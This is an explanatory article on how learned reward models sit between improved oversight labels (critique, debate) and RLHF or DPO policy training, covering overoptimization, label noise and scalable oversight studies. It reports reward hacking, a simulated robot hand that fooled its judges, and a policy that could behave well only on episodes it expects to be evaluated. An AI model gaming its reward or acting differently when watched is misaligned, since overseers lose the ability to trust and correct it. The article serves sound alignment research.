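# Learned reward models between better oversight labels and policy training

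## From an overseer's judgment to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train an AI model for tasks where nobody can write down in advance what makes an output good. People compare the model's outputs, and developers use the comparisons to steer its training. Casper, Davies and colleagues wrote in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that RLHF had become the central method for fine-tuning large language models.

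The policy is the model being trained to produce outputs. The overseer is whoever judges those outputs, and a label is one recorded judgment, usually a choice of the better of two outputs. In RLHF, developers first use the labels to fit a reward model, a separate model that predicts the overseer's judgment as a score. They then train the policy to raise that score, rather than training it directly on the labels.

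A policy may answer a technical question with twenty pages of argument, calculation and code. A person who reads the answer unaided may need a day and still miss an error. If an AI critic lists the suspected errors and quotes the passages, the same person only has to check the list. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for its safety research, gives the example of a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify the whole contract, but they can quickly judge a flaw of a few lines once it is pointed out.

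In critique, a model reads a question and an answer and writes comments on the answer's flaws, which the overseer reads before judging. The method relies on flaws being easier to check than to find. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw model-written critiques identified about 50% more flaws in summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who reviewed the answer with the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% figure covers only answers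 it had flagged.

*AI safety via debate* (2018) proposes a game between two models. Each answers the same question, they take turns making statements, and a human judge then decides which of them won. A debater wins by exposing the other's errors, so the judge can follow one line of argument instead of checking everything. The game favors the truth only if getting away with a lie is harder than refuting one, and researchers have not settled when that holds. Critique and debate are both forms of scalable oversight, the family of methods that let an overseer judge outputs too hard to judge unaided.

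### The steps of RLHF

The developer first samples two answers to a question $x$ from the policy, and the overseer picks the better one with the critic's comments available. Thousands of these choices make up the training set. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected choices between summaries of Reddit posts without using a critic, and released 64,832 comparisons.

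The labels then go into fitting the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues took a language model already trained to write summaries and added an output layer that produces a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ of answer $y$ to question $x$. A formula due to Bradley and Terry turns two scores into the probability that the overseer prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

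Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the choices the overseer actually made become as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the answer that won a comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost, the quantity to minimize is

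$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

with the average running over all labels. A reward model that puts the winner two points ahead incurs a loss of 0.13 on that label, and one that puts it two points behind incurs 2.13. The true quality of the answers appears nowhere in this expression. A label from an overseer who missed the error on page fourteen pulls on the reward model exactly as hard as a correct one.

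Now the developer can train the policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts it to produce answers with high scores, less a penalty for drifting away from the policy $\pi_0$ that training started from:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

The score in this objective is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, which is how good an answer is by the standard the designers intend. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has drifted from $\pi_0$. It is the average, over answers the new policy produces, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under the new policy than under $\pi_0$, in units called nats. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those on which the reward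 model was trained.

The objective has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to analyze what training does to a policy:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training reweights answers that the starting policy could already give. If one answer scores $\beta$ higher than another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of about 2.7. With a smaller $\beta$, the same difference in score moves the policy further. Practical algorithms only approximate this solution.

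A developer can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This is the simplest form of optimization against a reward model, and it changes no weights. Selection multiplies an answer's probability by $nU^{\,n-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than that answer. With $n = 16$, an answer with the top score becomes 16 times as likely as before, and one with the median score becomes about two thousand times less likely. The KL divergence from the starting policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 nats for a thousand.

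The procedure can work very well. In the summarization study, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

### Overseer error and reward-model error

Suppose the overseer could judge every answer the policy might ever write, and write $J(x,y)$ for the score that those judgments would imply. Write $r^{*}(x,y)$ for the true reward. Then the proxy reward splits into three parts:

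$$r(x,y) \;=\; \underbrace{r^{*}(x,y)}_{\text{true reward}} \;+\; \underbrace{J(x,y) - r^{*}(x,y)}_{\text{overseer error}} \;+\; \underbrace{r(x,y) - J(x,y)}_{\text{reward-model error}}$$

This holds by definition if all three scores are on the same scale. It is useful because the two errors have different causes.

Overseer error comes from what the overseer cannot see or fails to notice. Casper and colleagues retell a case in which people trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object by judging flat images of it. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping on the screen. A reward model that predicted their judgments perfectly would have reproduced the mistake, because the people approved of what they saw.

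Reward models also err because they are trained on a limited number of labels, covering a limited range of answers, and many different scoring rules fit the same labels. Casper and colleagues list this among the fundamental problems of RLHF, because a reward model can generalize badly even when every label is correct. They list scalable oversight separately, under the collection of feedback. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also distinguish a mismatch between the reward model and the labels from a mismatch between the labels and human intent. Their experiments contain only the first kind of mismatch, because a large "gold" reward model both supplies the labels and serves as the ground truth.

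A critic changes the overseer's judgment $J$, so it affects overseer error, but the reward model still has to predict that judgment. Suppose a twenty-page answer with a buried mistake deserves a score of 2. An unaided overseer would miss the mistake and score the answer 5, and a reward model trained on such judgments also gives it 5. The excess is all overseer error. With a critic's help, the overseer would find the mistake and score the answer 2. The developer collects new labels and fits a new reward model, but this model cannot tell answers with buried mistakes from sound ones, and it gives the answer 4.5. Overseer error has fallen from 3 to 0, but reward-model error has risen from 0 to 2.5, so the policy has almost as much incentive to write such answers as before.

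A reward model can be a bottleneck because better judgments help the policy only as far as the reward model can reproduce them on the answers the policy goes on to write. More consistent labels can also improve the reward model, since they are easier to learn from. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics without planting known bugs in the code, the people comparing critiques agreed with each other less and the resulting critics were much worse. The researchers suspect that the noisier labels produced a worse reward model.

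Reward-model error can be small in practice on ordinary pairs. On summaries of news articles, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). The errors are easier to see when the pairs isolate a particular feature. In the same study, when a labeler had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the better version higher in only 62.6% of cases, while a separate group of people chose it in 76.4%.

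Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this more widely in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They rewrote answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, keeping the rest as constant as they could, and compared reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people. The choices conflicted in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half of the cases involving jargon or vagueness. The added features correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's. The researchers built these pairs to expose weaknesses, so the figures don't estimate how often a reward model errs on a typical pair, but a policy in training also produces answers unlike those in typical pairs.

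### Overoptimization

Both errors are part of the proxy reward, so training can raise the proxy reward without improving the answers. Gao and colleagues work through the mildest case, in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise. Selecting high-scoring answers then partly selects for noise that happens to be positive. If noise accounts for half the variance of the scores, the policy still improves, but only half of the apparent gain is real.

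The reward model makes worse errors when training pushes the policy toward answers unlike those in the labels. Length is the standard example. Among the labeled answers, longer ones may well have been better, so the reward model learns to score length highly. Beyond some point extra length adds nothing, but few labeled answers were that long, so the score keeps rising. This mistake is easy to make because, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are over-represented among those that people chose, and RLHF amplifies even a slight skew of this kind.

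The exact solution above shows how strong the amplification can be. Suppose that half of the starting policy's answers are padded, and that the reward model scores padded answers half a point too high, with everything else equal. The share of padded answers rises from 50% to 62% at $\beta = 1$, and to more than 99% at $\beta = 0.1$. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that, under weak optimization, a feature becomes more common if the starting policy's answers that have it score higher on average than those that lack it. Optimization cannot amplify a feature that the starting policy never produces.

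Overoptimization is training a policy past the point where the true reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Stiennon and colleagues observed it when they trained a series of policies against one reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. Light optimization produced summaries that people liked better. With further optimization, people's preference for the summaries fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. Gao and colleagues simulated this process with a gold reward model in place of people. They fitted formulas to the rise and fall of the gold reward and found that the coefficients change smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. More labels also reduced the decline, though less regularly.

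Users had begun to notice ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this harmless habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same task without them. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, where the reward had never applied. OpenAI does not say whether a trained reward model or some other grader produced the scores, but either way, a slightly higher score was enough to teach the model a habit nobody had wanted.

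Work on scalable oversight mostly stops before policy training. McAleese and colleagues write that the ideal test of a critic would compare the final policies from RLHF with and without its help. That was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. They acknowledged that this might not hold, because critics may bring new and consistent biases into the labels. The reward model is another reason for doubt, because it is fitted to a finite set of labels and the optimizer exploits its mistakes. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain from better labels reaches the policy.

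## Deciding whether to train a reward model at all

A training run needs a score for every output the policy writes, and careful judgments are too expensive to collect for all of them. Developers usually amortize the cost by paying for a limited number of these judgments, training a cheap model to imitate them, and using that model to score everything else. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, covering less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and a reward function learned from those comparisons scored the rest. About an hour of human time was enough to train some new behaviors.

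Suppose a policy writes 500,000 answers during training, and a person working with an AI critic needs 20 minutes to judge each one. Judging all of them would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 90 years of full-time work. Labeling only 20,000 would take about 6,700 hours, and a reward model trained on those labels could then score all 500,000 without further human time. Real training runs can be even larger. For *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained a summarization policy for eight passes over roughly 117,000 Reddit posts, which comes to more than 900,000 summaries at one per post.

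If a run scores $N$ outputs and each judgment costs $c$, judging every output costs $cN$. If the developer instead uses $m$ judgments as labels to train a reward model that costs $s$ per score, the total is $cm + sN$, plus the cost of fitting the model. Training a reward model therefore lowers the total cost when the run scores far more outputs than the developer labels and a judgment costs far more than a score. A second run with the same reward model adds only $sN$.

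Spreading the same 6,700 hours evenly over all 500,000 answers would allow 48 seconds for each. Judging every answer this way avoids reward-model error, but an overseer with 48 seconds will miss most of what a critic could point out. The developer can instead have a small share of the answers judged for 20 minutes each and rely on a reward model to imitate those judgments on the rest. This amortization reduces overseer error but introduces some reward-model error.

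### Oversight as quality per unit of budget

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris (2024) argues that an AI taking a great many actions, each of which people could understand if they spent long enough on it, is a more central case for scalable oversight than the often-discussed AI whose actions no human could ever understand. People don't have that much time for every action, so the developer has to set a budget per action, which determines how subtle a flaw the overseer can catch. On this view, critique and debate are useful because they improve the overseer's judgments for the same money.

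Shlegeris grants that the distinction disappears for actions so subtle that checking one would consume a whole project's budget. A commenter on the post accepts the quantitative view but points to obfuscated arguments, which contain an error but are too large for anyone to find it. More hours of checking would not obviously solve that problem.

Under the budget view, the number of labels is also a choice. In the example, 6,700 hours would cover 80,000 five-minute labels or 1,000 labels that take almost seven hours each. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn from fewer examples, the best strategy may be to collect far fewer and far more expensive labels than developers do now. That would increase amortization, because the reward model would have to extend 1,000 judgments to half a million answers. Shlegeris also distinguishes throughput (how many labels a budget buys) from latency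 (how long each label takes to arrive). Late labels hurt training that depends on fresh feedback, and a reward model avoids the wait by scoring answers immediately.

If the overseer is itself an AI model and each judgment costs, say, one cent, scoring 500,000 answers costs $5,000, and there is little reason to train a reward model to imitate the overseer. More elaborate oversight costs more. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge votes eight times on each output, so scoring 500,000 answers this way would take four million votes in addition to the debates.

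### Scalar reward models and directly queried judges

A scalar reward model, the kind described so far, processes an answer once and returns one number, so it takes the least compute to run of the available options. It can also score a single answer on a fine scale, which is the form of feedback reinforcement learning needs.

Using an LLM judge requires no labels or fitting. The developer writes a prompt that explains how to grade, and the judge grades each output during training. Lee and colleagues compared this directly with amortization in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a language model supplies the labels instead of people. In the usual version, they trained a reward model on those labels. In "direct RLAIF", they asked the language model to rate each summary from 1 to 10, then used the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave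 each, as the reward.

When the same small model was used to label data for the reward model and to judge outputs directly, the direct version did better. People preferred its summaries to those of a baseline trained only by imitation 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy trained through a reward model. When they compared the two policies' summaries side by side, they chose the direct version's 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that distilling the judgments into a reward model may lose information, and that the reward model goes stale because it learned from outputs of the starting policy, while the policy keeps changing during training.

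The small model had a different task in each version, which slightly confounds the comparison. To produce labels, it compared two summaries, and it did this badly. In 56% of pairs, it favored the same position after the researchers swapped the order. They averaged the results from the two orders, which probably left many labels close to a tie. Rating one summary at a time avoids this problem, so some of the advantage may come from the different task.

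The same experiments provide rare evidence of how better labels affect a policy trained through a reward model, and the effect was small at most. Replacing the small labeler with a much larger one raised agreement with human preferences from 62.7% to 78.0%, but the resulting policy's win rate over the baseline rose only from 68% to 71%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A policy trained directly on the small labeler's scores, without a reward model, reached 74%. Summarizing Reddit posts may leave little room for improvement, and nobody compared the large-labeler policy side by side with the directly trained one.

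With direct querying, the developer pays for the judge at every step, which is why Lee and colleagues used the smallest model for it. A labeler that runs only once can be much larger. They also estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, and direct querying depends on judgments that cheap. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) also takes its reward directly from a language model's scores. A person who reads critiques for 20 minutes cannot supply rewards this way. Removing the reward model also leaves the judge's mistakes in place, and the policy then trains against them directly. Direct querying is therefore best suited to tasks that a cheap model already judges well, and least suited to tasks where the quality of the labels comes from human time or long debates.

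### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the labels but does without a separate reward model. It starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, $\pi^{*} \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$, and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

Any policy thus implies a reward function. The extra term is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels when this expression replaces the scores in the reward model's loss:

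$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training on this loss raises the probability of winning answers relative to losing ones, measured against the starting policy. It needs no reinforcement learning and, in its basic form, no new outputs during training. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, DPO is simpler and often performs well, but carefully tuned RLHF on new outputs can beat it on harder preference data.

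DPO is also prone to overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$, which sets the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. GPT-4 compared the results with reference summaries. As the policies drifted further, quality rose and then fell, much as it does in RLHF. When $\beta$ was low, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model declined almost immediately. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected summaries, was less prone to overoptimization. Correcting for length did not solve the problem.

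This happens because a finite set of labels leaves most answers undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give a small example with three possible answers and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first answer to the second and one the reverse. The loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally probable. A policy can meet this condition by splitting its probability between them, or by putting almost all of it on the third answer, which no overseer judged. A separate reward model's score for the third answer would be just as arbitrary, but the developer could test that model before the policy learned from it. DPO doesn't allow this check because the arbitrary choice is already part of the policy.

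DPO therefore saves computation and engineering effort, but it still has to generalize from the same 20,000 labels. Developers can also run DPO online by sampling new pairs from the current policy during training. Something has to judge those pairs, so developers again have to decide whether to train a reward model.

### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

Paul Christiano has proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a different way to reduce the overseer's work. The agent has to do well on every episode (one attempt at a task, such as one answer), but the overseer evaluates only a small fraction of them. The agent can still learn from what happens in the other episodes, but without a reward. Evaluating 4% of 500,000 episodes again takes 20,000 judgments and 6,700 hours.

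Unlike in ordinary RLHF, the overseer's expensive judgments are themselves the reward, and a learned predictor is only one possible way to use the unlabeled episodes. The labeled episodes come from the current policy, so the overseer's judgments keep up with changes in the policy's behavior. If the policy finds a kind of answer that a learned predictor overrates, the overseer will see some of those answers, and the training signal can correct the mistake.

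Rare failures are the difficulty, because a policy that does something harmful once in 10,000 episodes will do it only about twice in 20,000 evaluations, which gives the learner little to learn from. The policy must also be unable to tell which episodes the overseer will evaluate, since otherwise it could earn full reward by behaving well only on those. An algorithm that learned only from the labeled episodes would avoid reward-model error but leave 96% of the run unused. How well the method works therefore depends on how much it can learn from unlabeled episodes, and a reward model is the most obvious way to do that. Later algorithms choose which outputs to label instead of drawing them at random.

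### What imitation discards

A critique or debate transcript helps the overseer give an answer a better label, but the reward model is usually trained to predict that label from the question and answer alone.

Suppose that one in six answers of some type hides a mistake, and that the critic shows the overseer every mistake, so the overseer correctly gives sound answers a 5 and flawed ones a 2. A reward model that cannot find the mistakes itself can do little better than give all these answers about their average score, 4.5, as it did for the twenty-page answer with the buried mistake. More labels of the same kind only make its estimate of the average more precise. The policy can then drift toward flawed answers without losing reward. If half of its answers contain a hidden mistake, their average quality falls from 4.5 to 3.5, but the reward model's scores stay the same.

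The loss is sometimes only partial. Given enough labels, a capable reward model may learn which features tend to accompany hidden mistakes, or learn to find the mistakes themselves. But a label records only which of two answers was preferred, so the reward model has to infer what the critic stated directly.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate improved labels when the critic was better than a judge who saw only the answer, and when the judge could use the critic's argument. A reward model that reads only the answer is in much the same position as the judge without a critic. The paper also found that a single independent critique recovered most of the benefit of debate, so giving the reward model one critique of each answer it scores may help with little extra compute.

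### Reward models that read critiques

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) tried this remedy in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*. They had a language model critique every answer in 5,000 human-labeled pairs, attached each critique to its answer, and trained scalar reward models on the combined text. At test time, the same language model critiqued the new answers. They estimate that one pair with good critiques was as useful for training as about 40 ordinary pairs. In the running example, a gain of that size would matter more than any plausible change in the labeling budget.

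The benefit of critiques depended heavily on the critic and on the starting model. For a reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter base model, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy on reasoning and coding pairs from 54.5% to 75.0%, while critiques from a weak 7-billion-parameter chat model lowered it to 43.1%. With a stronger, instruction-tuned starting model, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 87.1%, but raised it on deliberately tricky chat questions from 73.9% to 82.5%. A critique helps when it contains something the reward model would have missed, and otherwise it can mislead. Ye and colleagues measured accuracy on fixed pairs and did not train policies, so they did not test whether a policy would learn to write answers that the critic misjudges.

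### Reward models that write critiques

A generative reward model is a language model that writes its own critique of the answers, usually two at a time, before giving a verdict. Unlike an off-the-shelf LLM judge, it has been trained on labels for the task. Writing out its reasoning may help it recover the evidence that imitation discards, and the developer can let it reason for longer on each answer. In *RRC* (2026), which turns such a model's rankings into rewards, policies improved when the reward model used more computation for its judgments. Each score takes more computation because of the extra text, so amortization saves less.

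Developers often train these models by rewarding correct verdicts, but a model can reach a correct verdict for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with critiques that people had written for the same pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the better answer but gave a flawed critique in 26% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 34%, and a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model in 44%. The mismatch almost vanished on math problems, where a guess is rarely right. When there are only two possible verdicts, training on the verdict alone rewards many lucky guesses.

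Human critiques can supply the missing signal, if the developer keeps them along with the verdicts. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model by rewarding it both for choosing the right answer and for making the same main points as a human critic. In a check on 49 hand-labeled cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a critique was sound 73% of the time on its own and 92% when it could compare the critique's main points with those of a human critique.

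Such critiques are expensive, so *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small number could improve training on a larger set. Of its 60,000 labeled pairs, 12,000 had human critiques. A helper model learned from these to write a checklist of the points a good critique of a given pair should cover. A second component checked the reward model's critiques against the checklist. The reward model earned extra credit for points it covered correctly, but only if its verdict was also right. After training, the reward model worked without these two components.

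Compared with training on verdicts alone, Li and colleagues' use of critiques raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 65.9% to 69.2% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 67.4% to 70.3% for a 12-billion-parameter one. In the same tests, the method of Wang and colleagues did about as well as verdict-only training, so the way a developer uses the critiques seems to matter. Li and colleagues then trained policies against the 12-billion-parameter reward models. On a test of following explicit instructions, the starting policy scored 84.8%. Training against the verdict-only reward model lowered this to 83.7%, while training against the critique-trained one raised it to 87.1%. On a set of hard open-ended prompts, the starting policy scored 15.2, the policy trained against the verdict-only model 19.2, and the policy trained against the critique-trained model 21.4. These runs lasted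 only 100 steps, too few to show how the reward models hold up under prolonged optimization.

Written reasoning looked less useful in longer runs. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some creative-writing judges to reason before giving a verdict and others to give the verdict at once. A 32-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels and rated the resulting policies. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on fixed pairs of human-written stories. But when the judges supervised policies through online DPO, the answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight settings. At their peaks, the policies trained with answer-only judges led by an average of 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two in three comparisons.

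This does not prove that reasoning makes a reward model easier to exploit. Raychev and colleagues trained the two versions with different methods, and the gold model was an answer-only judge from the same model family, so it may have shared the answer-only judges' biases. When a different language model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it picked the answer-only story in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line, which does not suggest good writing.

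The judge's size had a clearer effect. Replacing a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the rating of the same 4-billion-parameter policy from 1467 to 1630. A developer who trains a reward model can often make it larger than the policy, and in these experiments that was a safer choice than having the reward model write out its reasoning.

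## Improving the labels and knowing which errors remain

A larger reward model copies its labels more closely, including the wrong ones. Wrong labels do more harm when the mistakes follow a pattern. A tired overseer who sometimes clicks the wrong button makes random errors, which fall on good and bad answers alike and largely cancel out over many labels. An overseer who tends to prefer confident answers makes systematic errors. These all favor confident answers, so the reward model learns to score confidence as if it were the goal.

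### The cost of random errors

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ that a careful overseer prefers the first of two answers, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores. Suppose that a slip reverses the recorded choice with probability $e$, whatever the answers contain. The label then favors the first answer with probability

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

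Slips pull this probability toward 50%, but the better answer still wins more often as long as $e$ is below one half. Its margin over 50% shrinks by the factor $1-2e$. The number of labels needed to detect a small margin grows with the inverse square of the margin, so the cost of slips grows quickly. Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity, makes this exact:

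$$I(\Delta) = \frac{(dq/d\Delta)^2}{q(1-q)} = (1-2e)^2\,\frac{p^2(1-p)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

On a close pair, $p$ and $q$ are both about one half, and the information per label is $(1-2e)^2/4$. Without slips it would be $1/4$. With 10% of labels flipped, each label carries 64% of that information, so the developer needs about 1.6 times as many labels. With 25% flipped, the developer needs four times as many, and with 40% flipped, 25 times as many.

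Pairs with a clear winner lose more information to flipped labels than close pairs do. If a careful overseer would choose the better answer 95% of the time, flipping 10% of the labels leaves only a quarter of the information, because most of the surprising labels are then flips. Flips also compress the scores. A reward model trained without correcting for them will score a two-point lead as about 1.4 points. The answers stay in the same order, but the policy has less incentive to improve at the same KL penalty.

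Errors cancel out only if the reward model does not memorize them. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the expected training loss on an example as $1-\rho$ times the loss against the correct label plus $\rho$ times the loss against a wrong one, where $\rho$ is the probability that the label is wrong. A large model can reduce the second term by fitting individual mistakes. They also point out that $\rho$ varies between examples in preference data, since people make more mistakes on complex or ambiguous prompts.

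### Why more labels do not remove a systematic error

In a hypothetical set of comparisons, each pair contains a confident wrong answer and a hesitant correct one. A careful overseer would choose the correct answer 90% of the time, but the actual overseer's labels are reversed with probability 70%. The correct answer therefore wins only 34% of the labels (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7). A hundred labels would give an estimate of this figure to within about nine percentage points, and ten thousand to within about one, but the reward model would still learn to rank the wrong answer higher.

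A systematic error does not have to reverse the order to matter. Suppose the overseer adds a bonus $b$ to the score of any confident answer. After $m$ labels on close pairs that bear on the same difference in score, the expected squared error of the estimate is roughly

$$b^2 + \frac{4}{m(1-2e)^2}$$

More labels shrink only the second term, the random part of the error. With a bonus of half a point and 10% random flips, the two terms are equal at 25 labels. At 1,000 labels the random part is 0.006, while the systematic part is still 0.25. Policy training can amplify the half-point bonus, just as it amplified padding in the earlier example.

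Hosking and Blunsom (2023) tested this preference for confidence in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by having language models write answers that varied in assertiveness. A more assertive tone skewed how many factual errors annotators perceived, so asking annotators to count errors instead of stating a preference doesn't fully solve the problem. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive.

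Rating errors that look random can still bias labels in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated identical or very similar material more than once. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated two differently worded requests to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0 for harmfulness. In a dataset of harm ratings, inconsistent annotators rated content an average of 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than other annotators did. If their inconsistencies were pure noise, the averages would be the same. Removing these annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

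Part of this difference may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing the inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model. But a developer who assumes that annotators' errors cancel out could end up with a model that is too lenient about harm. Screening annotators in advance would not help much, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

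### What critics did for code review

To measure whether assistance improves labels, researchers need to know the right answer. McAleese and colleagues solved this in 2024 by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They also ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then used it to train the new critic, a model from the GPT-4 family.

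The critic caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. People who started from the critic's draft wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and made fewer false or trivial complaints than the critic did alone.

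Critics that raised more points caught more bugs but also reported more that did not exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating up to 28 candidate critiques and choosing among them with a bonus for length, but they did not know which balance would produce the best policy. Unrelated false reports add random noise to the labels, but if a critic repeatedly flags the same harmless coding habit and the overseer believes it, the error becomes systematic and the reward model will learn to penalize that habit.

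In the study's most direct test of label accuracy, critiques did not significantly help contractors. The contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but gave the critic only one attempt at each. On other tasks, models' ability to find flaws may keep pace with their ability to produce answers. For summaries, OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that larger models improved more at writing critiques than at writing the summaries themselves.

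### Combining human and AI judgments

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested another way to improve judgments. The researchers collected 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and asked people and an AI model, both with access to web search, to decide whether each sentence was accurate. The AI model rated every sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed with its majority verdict.

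Individual people were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of about five people raised this to 80.6%. If their mistakes had been independent and equally likely on every sentence, a vote of five would have reached about 90%. Most of the error remained after the vote, which suggests that many people misjudged the same sentences.

The AI model alone was right on 87.7% of sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 where its confidence was 62% or lower. The human majority vote was right on 71.3% of those 280. Using the human vote for them and the AI verdict for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, better than either alone. The gain is small because people decided only one sentence in seven, and it is slightly overstated because Jain and colleagues chose the cutoff using the same sentences.

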